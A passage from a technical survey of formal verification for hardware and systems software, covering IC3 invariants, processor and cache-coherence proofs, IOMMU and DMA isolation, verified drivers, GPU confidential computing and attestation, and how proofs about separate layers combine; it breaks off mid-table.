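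The usual solution is to add an invariant. Let Q be the property that `pickA` and `pickB` are never both 1. Suppose P and Q are true in one cycle. If the memory is busy, the picks stay the same and both grants become 0. If it is not busy, the grants copy the old picks, which by Q are not both 1, and `pickB` can become 1 only if `requestA` is 0. P and Q therefore remain true in every later cycle.

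### Searching for the invariant

Property-directed reachability, also known as IC3, finds such invariants automatically. It maintains a series of formulas called frames. Frame Fᵢ describes all states that the circuit can reach within i cycles, and possibly some that it can't. For the arbiter, the search could go like this:

1. F₀ contains only the initial state, and F₁ starts as P.
2. The tool looks in F₁ for a state that can violate P in the next cycle. It finds the one with both picks at 1 and both grants at 0.
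3. It checks whether F₀ can lead to this state in one cycle. It can't, so the tool may exclude the state from F₁.
4. It tries to exclude more states at once by dropping details. The values of the grants don't matter, but without either pick the description would include reachable states. The tool therefore excludes every state with both picks at 1, which is exactly Q.
5. No state in F₁ can now violate P in the next cycle. The tool adds F₂ and finds that Q also holds one cycle after any state in F₁. The two frames are identical, so P and Q together are an inductive invariant, and the proof is complete.

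The algorithm returns either a run that violates the property, which engineers can replay, or an invariant that another program can check (*IC3-Evolve*, 2026). Users therefore don't have to trust the model checker itself. The Hardware Model Checking Competition now requires such evidence for bit-level properties, and *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, 2025) found that checking the certificates took little extra effort. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports that nine of 992 certificates for proofs were incorrect.

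### State explosion

Even a small processor has an enormous number of states. In a 32-bit RISC-V design, the 31 writable general-purpose registers alone can hold 2⁹⁹² combinations of values. Property-directed reachability avoids listing the states one by one, but it needs an invariant that fits in a reasonable amount of space.

Su and colleagues give an example where this fails. A circuit adds three numbers in two ways, (a + b) + c and (a + c) + b. In the first cycle, it stores a + b, c, a + c and b in registers r₁ to r₄. In the second, it adds r₁ to r₂ and r₃ to r₄, and the two results should be equal. The invariant is just r₁ + r₂ = r₃ + r₄, but the standard algorithm describes states through conditions on individual bits. Because of carries, the number of conditions it needs grows exponentially with the width of the numbers.

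In the 2025 competition, the organisers first removed the problems that every tool could solve within ten seconds. The best tool, rIC3, then solved 274 of 330 bit-level problems about safety properties, with an hour for each. Across all bit-level tracks, 86 of 594 problems remained unsolved by any tool.

### Processors against their instruction sets

An ISA describes instructions as if the processor ran them one at a time. A real processor overlaps them, and its forwarding logic passes a result to the next instruction before the result reaches a register. The property to prove is that the processor still produces the same results as running the instructions one at a time.

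*End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how Arm checks this. The model checker starts with an empty pipeline and tries all sequences of instructions up to a bound. It extracts the register contents immediately before and after the last instruction. If that instruction is an addition, the target register must afterwards contain the sum of the values that the two source registers held before it.

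This simple check exposed a bug in a processor that starts two instructions at once. An instruction could read its input from the wrong place if the previous instruction was conditional and its condition was false. The shortest sequence that triggered the bug had five instructions, and the model checker found it in two minutes. A tester would have needed to know the processor's forwarding paths in detail to find the bug by simulation.

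To cover the rest of the instruction set, Arm wrote a tool that translates its official manuals into specifications for the model checker. The manual for its larger processors describes 1,280 instruction encodings in more than 2,500 pages. Reid and colleagues applied the method to eight processors, from microcontrollers with three pipeline stages to 64-bit out-of-order designs, and found bugs in all of them. Four of the processors were already in the last stage of development, when Arm's lead partners evaluate a design. *Verifying against the official ARM specification* (Reid, 2016) reports that the comparison also exposed mistakes in the specification.

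All these checks are bounded, and they leave out instruction fetch, address translation and most exception handling. Arm verifies floating-point arithmetic and the memory system separately. Even so, 46% of the bugs affected floating-point, vector or memory instructions, because the checks cover the control logic around those units.

The open-source framework riscv-formal checks RISC-V processors. According to YosysHQ's *Verification procedure*, it checks single instructions and also whether the processor loses track of the program's order, returns an old register value or freezes. To rule out a freeze, it requires the next instruction to finish within the number of clock cycles the check covers. Its list of supported instructions includes integer arithmetic and bit manipulation but not floating-point or atomic operations.

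These checks are bounded by default. The usual depth is 10 to 50 cycles, according to *Formal Verification of RISC-V cores with riscv-formal*, and checks of larger cores may not reach that depth. The hardware blog ZipCPU (2020) describes a test of Ri5cy, an open core, that found six bugs in the first 12 cycles but could not go beyond them.

Su and colleagues turned many of these bounded checks into proofs for runs of any length. They gave a language model, ChatGPT-5.2, the processor's RTL and a counterexample to induction, and asked it for an invariant that rules out the counterexample. Bounded model checking filters out many false suggestions. The rest must pass an inductive proof, so a false suggestion wastes time but doesn't affect the correctness of the result.

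They applied the method to 76 checks on three small cores that existing tools had failed to prove in five hours:

| Core | Design | All checks | Unsolved before | Proved with the new invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERV | one pipeline stage | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| PicoRV32 | several cycles per instruction | 85 | 38 | 38, one after the time limit |
| SERV | processes one bit at a time | 42 | 33 | 0 |

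For multiplication and division instructions, the PicoRV32 proof covers only the control logic, because riscv-formal replaces the arithmetic with simpler operations on bits. Su and colleagues tried to verify the eight instructions with their original arithmetic, but every attempt failed. SERV was too slow for the method, because an addition takes about one cycle per bit and the shortest counterexamples can be nearly 100 cycles long.

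Similar instructions often need similar invariants. The check that exceeded the time limit, for the instruction "branch if greater or equal", took about six hours from scratch. It took 15 minutes when it started from the invariants for "branch if less than".

The CHERIoT-Ibex proof described earlier also covers runs of any length. A commercial model checker proved simple properties first, then used them to prove more complex ones.

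Proof assistants can be used to prove statements about whole families of processors. Kami, a framework for Rocq that researchers at MIT published in 2017, supports such proofs. Its main example is a system of pipelined cores with caches and a shared memory, which implements RISC-V's base integer instructions. The researchers proved that, for any number of cores, the system behaves as if each core ran one instruction at a time on a single memory. A model checker would need a new proof for each number of cores. But people had to write the Kami proof, and Reid and colleagues avoided theorem provers at Arm because it is hard to hire enough experts.

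### Cache coherence and deadlock

When cores have their own caches, several copies of the same data can exist. If core 1 changes its copy, core 2 may keep reading the old value. A coherence protocol prevents this with messages between the caches. Its usual invariant is that, at any time, either one cache may write a given block of memory or any number may read it, but not both. This resembles P, with write permission in place of the grant.

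A cache coherence protocol is hard to verify because its messages take time to arrive. Core 1 may request write access to a block while core 2's request for the same block is still in transit, and every order of arrival must lead to a legal state. Engineers therefore often check an abstract model of the protocol with two or three caches and one or two blocks. This check doesn't show that the protocol works with more caches or that the RTL follows it, for instance that a queue never loses a message.

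A proof assistant can solve the first problem. In 2022, the MIT group published Hemiola, a Rocq framework, and used it to prove two widely used kinds of protocol correct for several levels of caches. Protocols written in Hemiola can handle many requests at once but provably give the same results as handling them one at a time, so the rest of the proof can ignore overlapping requests. The group also turned these protocols into circuits for programmable chips.

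RTL checks usually cover less. One check in riscv-formal replaces main memory with a single word at an arbitrary address and tests whether reads return what the core last wrote there. Because the address is arbitrary, the check covers every address. It also works with a cache between the core and the memory, but it involves only one core, so it can't establish coherence between cores.

A coherent system can still deadlock. If two caches each wait for the other to respond, neither reads a wrong value, but both stop forever. Deadlock can also occur inside a processor. Arm used formal verification on a new part of its Cortex-A77, a cache for decoded instructions. *Formal Verification of Macro-op Cache for Arm Cortex-A77, and its Successor CPU* reports that this work revealed such a high risk to forward progress that the designers added a mode for avoiding deadlock. Formal verification therefore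 changed a commercial processor, but this is not a published proof that the processor never deadlocks.

### Controllers and security chips

A DRAM controller turns memory requests into commands for the memory chips. It has to open a row before reading it, wait a minimum time between certain commands and refresh each row before the data fade. In 2022, researchers in France published a Rocq framework that defines these timing rules and also requires the controller to answer every request within a fixed time. They proved that two designs meet both requirements, one that serves requests in order of arrival and one that gives each client a regular time slot. They ran the resulting code in a DRAM simulator, not in a product.

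Automatic tools can check smaller controllers. *NeuroAbs* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines a controller with 1,257 lines of RTL for I2C, a slow bus that connects simple devices such as temperature sensors. It proves that software reading a register gets the value it last wrote there. The proof does not cover what the controller sends over the bus.

A root of trust is a chip, or part of one, that holds secret keys and checks the first code a computer runs. OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust that has reached commercial products. Its main processor is Ibex, and lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) announced a version of the CHERIoT-Ibex proof for that core. OpenTitan's verification plan also relies on formal property checks for its interrupt controller, which selects the device request the processor handles first.

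Caliptra, another open design, comes from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA and is meant for data-centre chips. Its public repository includes formal properties for several cryptographic blocks.

These results cover parts of a chip. A security chip also needs properties that hold for the whole design, for example that no sequence of commands, resets and debug requests reveals a key. A correct processor doesn't guarantee this, because the key may leak through another block without any instruction reading it.

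### Accelerators without an instruction set

Most accelerators have no published ISA to check the RTL against. Software controls them by writing to their registers, and a single write can start a calculation that takes thousands of cycles. Instruction-level abstraction, which researchers at Princeton and elsewhere formalised in 2018, treats each of these writes as an instruction.

Suppose an accelerator has registers for two addresses, a length and a start signal. Three of its instructions only store a number in an address or length register. The fourth writes 1 to the start register, which makes the accelerator read two vectors of the given length from memory and store their dot product in a result register. This description leaves out the pipelines and buffers, as an ISA does for a processor.

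Engineers can verify the RTL by forward simulation, as they can for a kernel call. For each command, the tool must prove that the circuit and the description still match when the circuit finishes. The description must also specify what happens if software changes the length during a calculation. Informal manuals tend to leave out such cases.

### The NVDLA case study

NVIDIA has published the RTL of one AI accelerator, the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA), so outsiders can examine it. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyse the module that receives configuration requests and passes them to the accelerator's other units, some of which access memory directly.

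Each 50-bit request contains an address, data and two control bits, but doesn't identify its sender. The module therefore can't distinguish the operating system's requests from an untrusted program's. The language models identified this weakness and wrote tests for it. Of 31 simulated requests, 30 reached the units they addressed, and Hasan and colleagues counted each of these as a violation. The module also accepted the remaining request, which went to an unused address.

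Hasan and colleagues proved nothing formally, although their survey covers formal verification. Their simulation is still convincing because one line of the RTL permanently sets the signal for accepting requests to 1, so the module accepts every request in every run. The tests also addressed all 17 units. A formal proof would have been more useful for a positive claim, such as that no request ever reaches the wrong unit, since 31 tests can't establish that for all addresses and sequences.

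Despite this result, computers with an NVDLA may still be secure, because the rest of the chip may block untrusted requests before they reach this module. Hasan and colleagues recommend this as one solution. Chip designers who use NVDLA therefore have to verify this protection themselves.

### Language models that simplify the circuit

NeuroAbs, a system by Yan and colleagues, uses a language model to remove parts of the circuit, whereas Su and colleagues used one to add invariants. For example, verifying an addition instruction doesn't require modeling how the processor subtracts, so NeuroAbs can replace the result of a subtraction with an arbitrary value. The simplified circuit can do everything the original can and more, so any safety property proved for it also holds for the original.

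The language model, GPT-4o mini, suggests which expressions to replace. An SMT solver then checks that each new statement still allows every behavior the old one did. NeuroAbs rejects the suggestions that fail this check, about 5% of them. If the simplified circuit violates the property only because of an arbitrary value, NeuroAbs restores the original statement and tries again.

The benefit depends on the model checker. Average proof time fell from 607 to 335 seconds with AVR, but only from 18.7 to 16.9 seconds with rIC3. The language model takes 3.7 seconds on average to rewrite a single statement, so with rIC3 the simplification takes more time than it saves.

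NeuroAbs helped more with properties that were too hard to prove for runs of unlimited length. Bounded model checking can still check these properties, but only up to a limited number of cycles. On Flute, a RISC-V core with about 17,000 lines of RTL, it averaged 225 cycles in six and a half hours with NeuroAbs and 129 without it. On the slightly smaller Piccolo, NeuroAbs raised the average only from 109 to 125.

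### Commercial GPUs and TPUs

Little is publicly known about formal work on the control logic of the chips that train most AI models. In 2012, Intel engineers described a formal method as the main way of validating the floating-point unit in Intel's next graphics processor, but that work concerns arithmetic, not control logic. In 2021, NVIDIA bought Oski Technology, which specialised in formal verification. The purchase suggests that NVIDIA uses these methods on its own designs, but it doesn't show which properties NVIDIA has proved.

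Neither NVIDIA nor Google publishes the RTL of its data-centre accelerators, so outsiders can't fill this gap. Even with the RTL, a GPU's control logic would be much harder to verify than the cores in this section. Su and colleagues could not finish a proof even for SERV, a core of 3,161 lines that runs one instruction at a time.

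## Accelerators, device access and firmware

Accelerators, network cards and disk controllers use DMA, which bypasses the kernel's page tables.

Suppose the eight-page machine has an accelerator that works for guest A. To start a calculation, A's program specifies which page holds the input and which page should receive the result. The kernel's page tables are correct, so A's table contains only pages 0 to 3. But if the program specifies page 5 for the result, the accelerator overwrites B's data. If the program specifies page 5 for the input and page 0 for the result, A can learn something about B's data. The proof about `map` is still valid, because no instruction in A's program has accessed page 5.

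### What a proof must show about the IOMMU

The IOMMU checks each device's memory accesses against a table for that device. Suppose the kernel puts pages 2 and 3 into slots 2 and 3 of the accelerator's table and leaves the other slots empty. If A's program tries to access page 5, the IOMMU blocks the access because slot 5 is empty.

The IOMMU enforces whatever table the kernel gives it, so someone has to prove that the table is right. With D for the table of device d, the invariant is:

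for every device d and every slot s: if D[s] contains page p, then the guest that uses d also owns p

This invariant protects memory only under three further conditions:

- Guests and devices can't change the IOMMU's registers or tables.
- The IOMMU is active before any device can start a transfer.
- The kernel clears old entries from the IOMMU's cache, which holds recently used parts of the tables.

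Suppose page 3 passes from A to B, and the kernel removes it from the accelerator's table. The invariant holds, but the accelerator can keep writing to page 3 if the cache still contains the old entry. The kernel must therefore also clear the cache, and it must do so after removing the entry from the table. If it cleared the cache first, the device could load the old entry again before the kernel removed it.

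The proof still has to assume that the IOMMU works and that one device can't impersonate another. It also covers only main memory. If an accelerator keeps both guests' data in its own memory, it could copy B's data to page 2, and the IOMMU would allow the write because A owns page 2.

*Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) proved the invariant for SeKVM on Arm processors. SeKVM's core prevents Linux from accessing the IOMMU's registers directly, so every attempt by Linux to program the IOMMU goes to the core, which checks it. Before the core gives a page to a virtual machine, it also checks that no device belonging to anyone else can access that page. The part of the core that manages the IOMMU has about 500 lines of C and assembly.

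The proof revealed that HypSec, the unverified system on which SeKVM is based, had the cache problem because it did not clear the IOMMU's cache after removing a page. Li and colleagues let attackers control devices in their model, but they exclude side channels and assume that the hardware has no bugs.

### Kernels that leave DMA out of the proof

The seL4 proofs assume that devices with DMA are absent or behave well, so the drivers for such devices need their own proofs. Even a driver without DMA can halt the system on some architectures by writing to a read-only device register.

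An IOMMU can make the assumption about DMA reasonable, but only if it is configured correctly. *IOMMU solutions for seL4 (take ARM SMMUv3 for instance)*, which Qiu and Mao presented at a 2023 meeting of seL4 developers, describes work on supporting Arm's IOMMU. LionsOS uses an IOMMU when it runs an unmodified Linux driver in a virtual machine, and Heiser argues in *seL4* that this keeps the driver from compromising the rest of the system.

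Some chips have no IOMMU, so software has to check every DMA transfer. *Secure System Virtualization* (2020) presents a verified hypervisor for 32-bit Arm that does not support DMA, and explains how to add it. The hypervisor would have to intercept all writes to the DMA controller's registers, allow transfers only to pages that hold ordinary data rather than page tables, and keep count of the references to each page.

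These checks also require a formal model of the controller. Many controllers read their instructions from a list of descriptors in memory, each containing an address and a length. If a program can change a descriptor after the hypervisor has checked it, the check gives no protection. In *Formally Verified Isolation of DMA*, Haglund and Guanciale (2022) built a general model in the proof assistant HOL4 and proved that a controller stays isolated under certain conditions. They studied more than 20 controllers to identify shared features. An engineer can adapt the model to one controller instead of building a new one.

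Applying such results to real drivers is slow. *Verification of DMAC Device Driver Operations in HOL4*, a thesis on Intel's driver for a 10-gigabit network card, verifies only parts of the driver and calls this a first step towards proving memory isolation.

### Verified drivers

In *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake*, Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) verified a LionsOS driver for a 1-gigabit Ethernet controller. They wrote the driver in Pancake, a small language with a verified compiler, and modelled each device register with preconditions and postconditions. For example, the driver may write only one fixed value to one of the interrupt registers. A read from that register can return any 32-bit number, so the proof must hold for all of them.

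A LionsOS network driver has been proved to access only the intended device registers and descriptors, write only permitted values, and signal other components at the right times. It also passes on every packet's address and length unchanged. The driver has 411 lines, with 558 lines of annotations and 689 lines describing the device and the rest of LionsOS. One doctoral student with no previous verification experience did the work in about three months. The verified driver uses about 10% more processor time than the C version.

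However, Zhao and colleagues don't list one property that seL4 needs, which is that every address given to the controller lies in memory the controller may use. The driver gets these addresses from another component and passes them to the controller, even if one is the address of the kernel. Someone therefore has to verify that component too, or confine the controller with an IOMMU. The driver proof also relies on an unverified tool that translates the driver for an automated verifier, and no single theorem yet connects the driver proof to the compiler proof.

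Stewart and Malecha (2025), in *Verified ZynqMP DMA Driver in Concurrent Separation Logic*, verified a driver for a device that copies data from one part of memory to another. Their proof directly covers the addresses the device uses. They modelled the driver and the device as concurrent threads that share the device's state. When a copy begins, the driver hands ownership of the destination to the device, so the proof would fail if the driver used half-copied data.

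If the driver's copy function reports success, the destination contains exactly the bytes of the source, but after an error it may contain anything. Because this is a separation-logic contract, it also rules out writes anywhere else, provided the device behaves like the model. Stewart and Malecha also had to show that their assumptions allow every step the modelled device can take on its own. Otherwise, those assumptions could have excluded the behaviour that causes a bug.

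The theorem about xv6 also covers a disk driver. *OpenBSD formal driver verification with SeL4* (Nicolae, Irofti and Leustean, 2023) proves that the C code of an OpenBSD driver matches a model of its behaviour. These devices are all far simpler than a GPU.

A system can confine a driver that nobody can verify. *CAPIO* (2025) describes an earlier system, SUD, that runs unmodified Linux drivers as ordinary processes and uses an IOMMU to limit their devices, so a crash in the driver can't take down the kernel. But SUD can grant access to device registers only a whole page at a time, so a driver may get registers it doesn't need.

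### From a program to a GPU

Suppose a tenant's virtual machine runs a language model on a GPU. The program calls NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, and the driver in the tenant's kernel allocates GPU memory. The libraries and the driver put commands into queues, which the GPU reads. Firmware on a small control processor inside the GPU manages the GPU's resources, and the GPU's page tables determine which GPU memory each command can access. Large models need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. A network card receives users' questions and sends the answers.

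| Step | Property wanted | Closest proof | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program and libraries | never send out the weights by mistake | CUDA's code is closed, so outsiders can't attempt one | NVIDIA's own checks |
| Driver | gives each program only its own GPU memory | the much simpler Ethernet driver | the kernel part is open to review |
| Command queue | the GPU runs the tenant's commands, in order | the Ethernet driver's queues | signed commands in confidential mode |
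| GPU firmware | keeps tenants apart | company accounts of SPARK proofs for some firmware | NVIDIA's signature |
| GPU page tables | a tenant's entries name only that tenant's GPU memory | SeKVM's proof, for main memory | NVIDIA's own checks |
| Links between GPUs | only the tenant's GPUs can read the data | NVIDIA doesn't publish the design | encryption on recent GPUs |
| Network card | reaches only the tenant's network buffers | SeKVM's IOMMU proof | encryption before the data leave the guest |

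Zhao and colleagues knew of no earlier verified driver for a realistic, non-trivial device. Verifying a GPU driver would be a far bigger project. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) decoded 1,588 types of command that NVIDIA's driver can send to the GPU's firmware. A specification would have to define what each type does, whereas Hyperkernel has only 50 entry points to specify.

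Outsiders are even further from proving properties of the GPU itself, because its firmware is closed. Publishing a design doesn't by itself make it secure, however. For instance, Hasan and colleagues found that the configuration module in NVIDIA's open-source accelerator doesn't check who is sending a request.

### Sharing one GPU

A cloud provider can give one tenant a whole GPU or divide a GPU among several tenants. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature gives each tenant a fixed share of the processing units and memory.

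Suppose the accelerator in the eight-page machine has eight pages of its own memory, G0 to G7. A's model occupies G0 to G3 and B's occupies G4 to G7. The accelerator's firmware keeps a table for each guest and mistakenly enters G5 in A's table. A's program then copies G5 to page 2 of main memory and reads part of B's model, even though the kernel's page tables and the IOMMU's tables are correct.

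A proof that the GPU isolates its tenants would therefore need the same invariant as the hypervisor, but for the GPU's firmware and circuits. To show confidentiality, the proof would also have to compare two runs and account for any caches the tenants share. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of isolation problems in MIG and later work on leaks through GPU caches. Such attacks typically require direct access to the victim's GPU, and a tenant on a divided GPU has at least some of that access.

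Giving each tenant a whole GPU avoids simultaneous sharing, but the provider must still erase GPU memory between tenants and prevent one tenant from leaving altered firmware for the next.

### Protecting a guest from its own hypervisor

Confidential computing is meant to protect a guest even if an attacker controls the hypervisor. Intel and AMD processors can encrypt a guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. A GPU, however, can only calculate with unencrypted data. Since its Hopper generation, NVIDIA has therefore offered a mode that closes off a protected region of GPU memory from the host. Weights reach that region in four steps:

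1. The guest encrypts them in its private memory.
2. It places the encrypted data in a buffer that the host and the GPU can both access.
3. The GPU fetches the data by DMA.
4. The GPU checks that nobody has changed the data and decrypts them into the protected region.

The driver and the GPU first use SPDM, a standard protocol, to agree on a shared secret. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it for different channels. Counters prevent an attacker from replaying old data.

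The hypervisor can still stop the guest, since confidential computing doesn't cover availability. The tenant no longer has to trust the hypervisor to keep data secret, but must trust the processor, the GPU and the firmware of both. In 2024, researchers published a security module for AMD's confidential virtual machines and used Verus to prove its functional correctness, memory safety and secure information flow. Together with the proof for Arm's prototype firmware, this work shows that current methods can verify this kind of processor-side software.

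The public evidence about the GPU side comes from experiments. NVIDIA has not published a detailed specification, and its accounts differ on which of the GPU's processors handles attestation. Gu and colleagues therefore added monitoring code to the open parts of the driver and examined the shared buffers on a machine with H100 GPUs.

Researchers scanned the GPU's 16 MB register area from the host, as an attacker might. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations returned other values. NVIDIA doesn't document most of these registers, so nobody outside the company can say whether this is a risk.

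The commands from the driver to the firmware were encrypted, but most of their metadata was not. A malicious host could see the status of each command. It could also change the pointers that mark the next position in the queue, which might make the firmware skip, repeat or reorder commands without the host decrypting any. The time a memory transfer took also depended on its size, which could reveal how much data the driver was moving. Gu and colleagues could not assess the path that CUDA programs use, because the code is closed. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

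A specification for this queue would have to require that the firmware run each command the driver sent exactly once and in order, a property that encrypting the commands doesn't establish.

Newer hardware extends the protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that systems with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs also encrypt NVLink connections, which matters for models too large for one GPU. AMD's SEV-TIO lets a trusted device access a guest's encrypted memory directly, without a shared buffer. This simplifies transfers, but the tenant has to trust the device with that access. Gu and colleagues could not test either feature on their machine.

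### Attestation is not verification

Before sending model weights to a GPU, a tenant wants to know that the GPU is genuine and runs the right firmware. Attestation provides evidence of which code a machine has loaded, and verification provides evidence that this code is correct.

Each NVIDIA GPU has a secret key that the manufacturer burns into the chip. When the GPU starts, it combines the key with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign an attestation report. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash (a short fingerprint) of a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The tenant's software checks a chain of five certificates that links the report to NVIDIA. It then compares the hashes with a list of approved values, also from NVIDIA. If everything matches, the tenant can start using the GPU.

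Suppose the maker of the eight-page machine signs a kernel containing the faulty check `page < 4` and publishes its hash. Attestation succeeds because the machine runs exactly that kernel, but guest A can still map page −1. Similarly, a valid report from a GPU shows that it runs firmware NVIDIA has approved, which may still contain bugs.

A proof that a kernel is correct doesn't show a tenant that the provider's machine is running that kernel, so proofs and attestation work best together. The seL4 proof on RISC-V reaches the machine code, so an attestation report containing the hash of that code would let the tenant connect the proof to the running kernel. The same method would work for GPU firmware only if NVIDIA published a proof for a particular version.

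The attestation protocol also needs analysis, because an attacker might replay an old report or forward one from another machine. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) uses Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of protocols, to verify an attestation protocol for programs in confidential virtual machines. The proof assumes that the hardware produces correct reports and that the attacker can read, change and send any message on the network but can't break the encryption. Under these assumptions, the attacker can't learn the secrets, and an accepted result comes from the right program with the right inputs.

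That protocol doesn't involve a GPU. A search for formal analyses from 2025 and 2026 of GPU attestation protocols found none, though it was too narrow to show that none exist. Even a perfect protocol proof would not cover mistakes in the firmware that implements it.

### "The hypervisor is verified, so the model weights are isolated"

This argument moves from a theorem about one program to a claim about data that pass through many. It needs at least the following premises:

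- *The proof covers every operation that could expose the weights.* For a GPU, this includes assigning the device to a guest and filling in the IOMMU's tables. SeKVM's proof covers the IOMMU, but SeKVM is a research prototype. For the Nitro Isolation Engine, the management of PCI devices is still future work.
- *The hardware enforces the tables.* The hypervisor proofs assume this. For commercial processors and their IOMMUs, the tenant has to rely on the manufacturer.
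- *The weights stay in memory that the hypervisor controls.* This is false once the model runs on a GPU with its own memory. No further proof about the hypervisor can fix it, because the GPU's firmware and circuits control access there.
- *The GPU keeps tenants apart.* With a whole GPU, the tenant depends on the GPU to erase its memory and reject altered firmware. With part of a GPU, the tenant also depends on the GPU's page tables and on how it divides its caches.
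- *The links and the network card reveal nothing.* Encryption can protect the contents if the keys are safe. Outsiders can still see when data move and roughly how much.
- *The tenant's own software keeps the weights secret.* The program that answers users' questions has to read the weights, and the hypervisor must let it use the network. An attacker who takes over that program can send them out. Confidential computing doesn't help either, since the guest holds the keys.
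- *Nobody can infer the weights from timing.* SeKVM's proof excludes side channels.

The hypervisor proof does support the narrower claim that another tenant's program can't read the weights with ordinary instructions while they are in main memory. This holds only if the proof covers every operation the hypervisor performs and its assumptions are true. The guarantee is useful because a hypervisor bug could otherwise expose every tenant on the machine.

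A tenant who uses confidential computing doesn't have to assume that the hypervisor is correct, provided the processor and GPU protect the guest as intended. But the tenant still has to rely on the GPU's firmware, because the weights must be unencrypted inside the GPU.

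## From verified components to whole systems

A proof about a hypervisor does not cover the GPU firmware that handles the same data. To get a guarantee for a whole machine, engineers have to combine proofs about its parts, and each proof depends on assumptions about the other parts.

### When two proofs combine

The theorem about each layer has the form "if the assumption is true, the guarantee is true". A simple computer might have three such theorems:

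- If the circuit behaves as its RTL describes, the processor follows the instruction-set model M.
- If the processor follows the model M′, the kernel meets the specification S.
- If the kernel meets the specification S′, the application has the property T.

These combine only if M implies M′ and S implies S′. M implies M′ when M′ allows every behaviour that M allows, so the kernel proof covers everything the processor may do. Together they give a single theorem: if the circuit behaves as its RTL describes, the application has property T. The intermediate models and specifications do not appear in this theorem, so nobody has to trust them.

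A proof that M implies M′ requires both to be stated in the same logic. If one team verifies the kernel in Isabelle and another verifies the processor in Rocq, someone has to translate one of the models, and an error in the translation can invalidate the combined result. Sail, the language of RISC-V's official formal description, reduces this risk because its tools translate a single description into the languages of several proof assistants. The tools can still have bugs, though, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found one in the translation to Lean while they were verifying xv6.

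Even two proofs about the same processor may be incompatible. Functional correctness proofs usually match the processor to its ISA only loosely, because several instructions are in the pipeline at once, whereas tools that check leakage contracts assume an exact match. Lau and colleagues knew of no work that had combined two such proofs into one theorem.

### A kernel and a chip that disagree about order

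Suppose the eight-page machine has two processor cores, and page 5 is about to pass from B to A. The page contains B's secret number, 42. Core 1 erases the page and then signals that the page is ready. Core 2 waits for the signal before it gives the page to A.

```
core 1:              core 2:
page5 = 0            if (ready == 1)
ready = 1                give page5 to A
```

The kernel's developers proved this code secure under sequential consistency, a model in which memory accesses happen one at a time and each core's accesses happen in program order. If core 2 reads 1 from `ready`, core 1 must already have erased the page, so A reads 0.

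Arm processors follow a weaker model. They may let other cores see two writes to different addresses in the opposite order, so that a core can continue while a slow write is in progress.

| Order in which core 2 sees the writes | What A can read | Sequential consistency | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| erase, then signal | 0 | allowed | allowed |
| signal, then erase | 42 | forbidden | allowed |

The kernel proof is correct and the chip follows its manual, but the combination still leaks B's secret because the chip's model allows a behaviour that the kernel's model forbids. An x86 processor would keep the two writes in order, so the same source code could be secure on x86 and insecure on Arm. On Arm, the programmer has to add a barrier on each core, which is an instruction that stops the processor from reordering accesses across it.

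SeKVM's security proof had this problem because it used a sequentially consistent model, while SeKVM runs on Arm. A follow-up paper in 2021 set conditions on how a program synchronises its cores and accesses shared memory. It proved that most proofs on the simpler model also hold on Arm's weaker one for programs that meet these conditions, and then that SeKVM meets them. The extra theorem supplies the missing step from M to M′.

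### One theorem for a lightbulb controller

Researchers have produced proofs that cover a whole system, from the application down to the processor, only for small systems. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) reports the first such proof for a realistic embedded system, a controller that switches a lightbulb on and off in response to Ethernet commands. The application, device drivers, compiler and RISC-V processor form one mathematical object in the proof assistant Coq.

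The top-level theorem describes only what the processor exchanges with its devices. After a start-up sequence, the controller repeatedly checks for a packet. It switches the light if the packet contains a valid command and ignores invalid packets. The theorem states that every run of the processor matches the beginning of such a sequence. Like the theorem about xv6, it is a safety property.

Erbsen and colleagues argue that interfaces attract bugs because the developers on either side work from subtly different assumptions. Verifying both sides against the same formal model of the interface exposes the differences. Their processor, for instance, fetches instructions from a copy of memory that later writes do not update, so if a program overwrote its own code, the processor would keep running the old version. The instruction-set model therefore forbids programs to run code they have overwritten,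 and the software proof has to show that the software never does so.

*Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, a later paper from the same line of work, covers all the software on a small server that flips one bit of state when it receives an authenticated message. The developers used several verification tools, but Coq checks the combined proof. The only programming language in the theorem is machine code, so a reader doesn't need to trust a compiler or know the semantics of any C-like language.

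### Knox and Parfait

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device with a single job, such as signing certificates with a key that must never leave it. The time the device takes to sign could reveal the key, so functional correctness is not enough. Knox, a framework from MIT, directly compares an HSM's circuit, including its software, with a short specification. It uses an SMT solver, which cannot prove that optimised code on a pipelined processor correctly implements the mathematics of public-key cryptography.

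Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (2024), describe a successor called Parfait that divides the gap into steps. Each step uses information-preserving refinement, which compares two worlds. In the real world, an attacker controls the device's input wires and reads its output wires in every clock cycle. In the ideal world, the attacker interacts with an emulator that can query the specification but has no access to the secrets. If the attacker can't distinguish the two worlds, the device reveals nothing beyond the specification's responses.

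In Parfait's proofs, the emulator computes with dummy data where the device uses secrets. Suppose the device multiplies by a secret bit, and its multiplier is faster when an operand is zero. If the secret bit is 1 and the dummy bit is 0, the device responds later than the emulator, so the proof fails.

Ordinary refinement can lose secrecy between two levels, as the program that always outputs a secret bit showed. Information-preserving refinement does not, and Athalye and colleagues proved in Coq that it is transitive. They could therefore verify each pair of neighbouring levels by a different method:

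| Level | One step is | Proof that it refines the level above |
|---|---|---|
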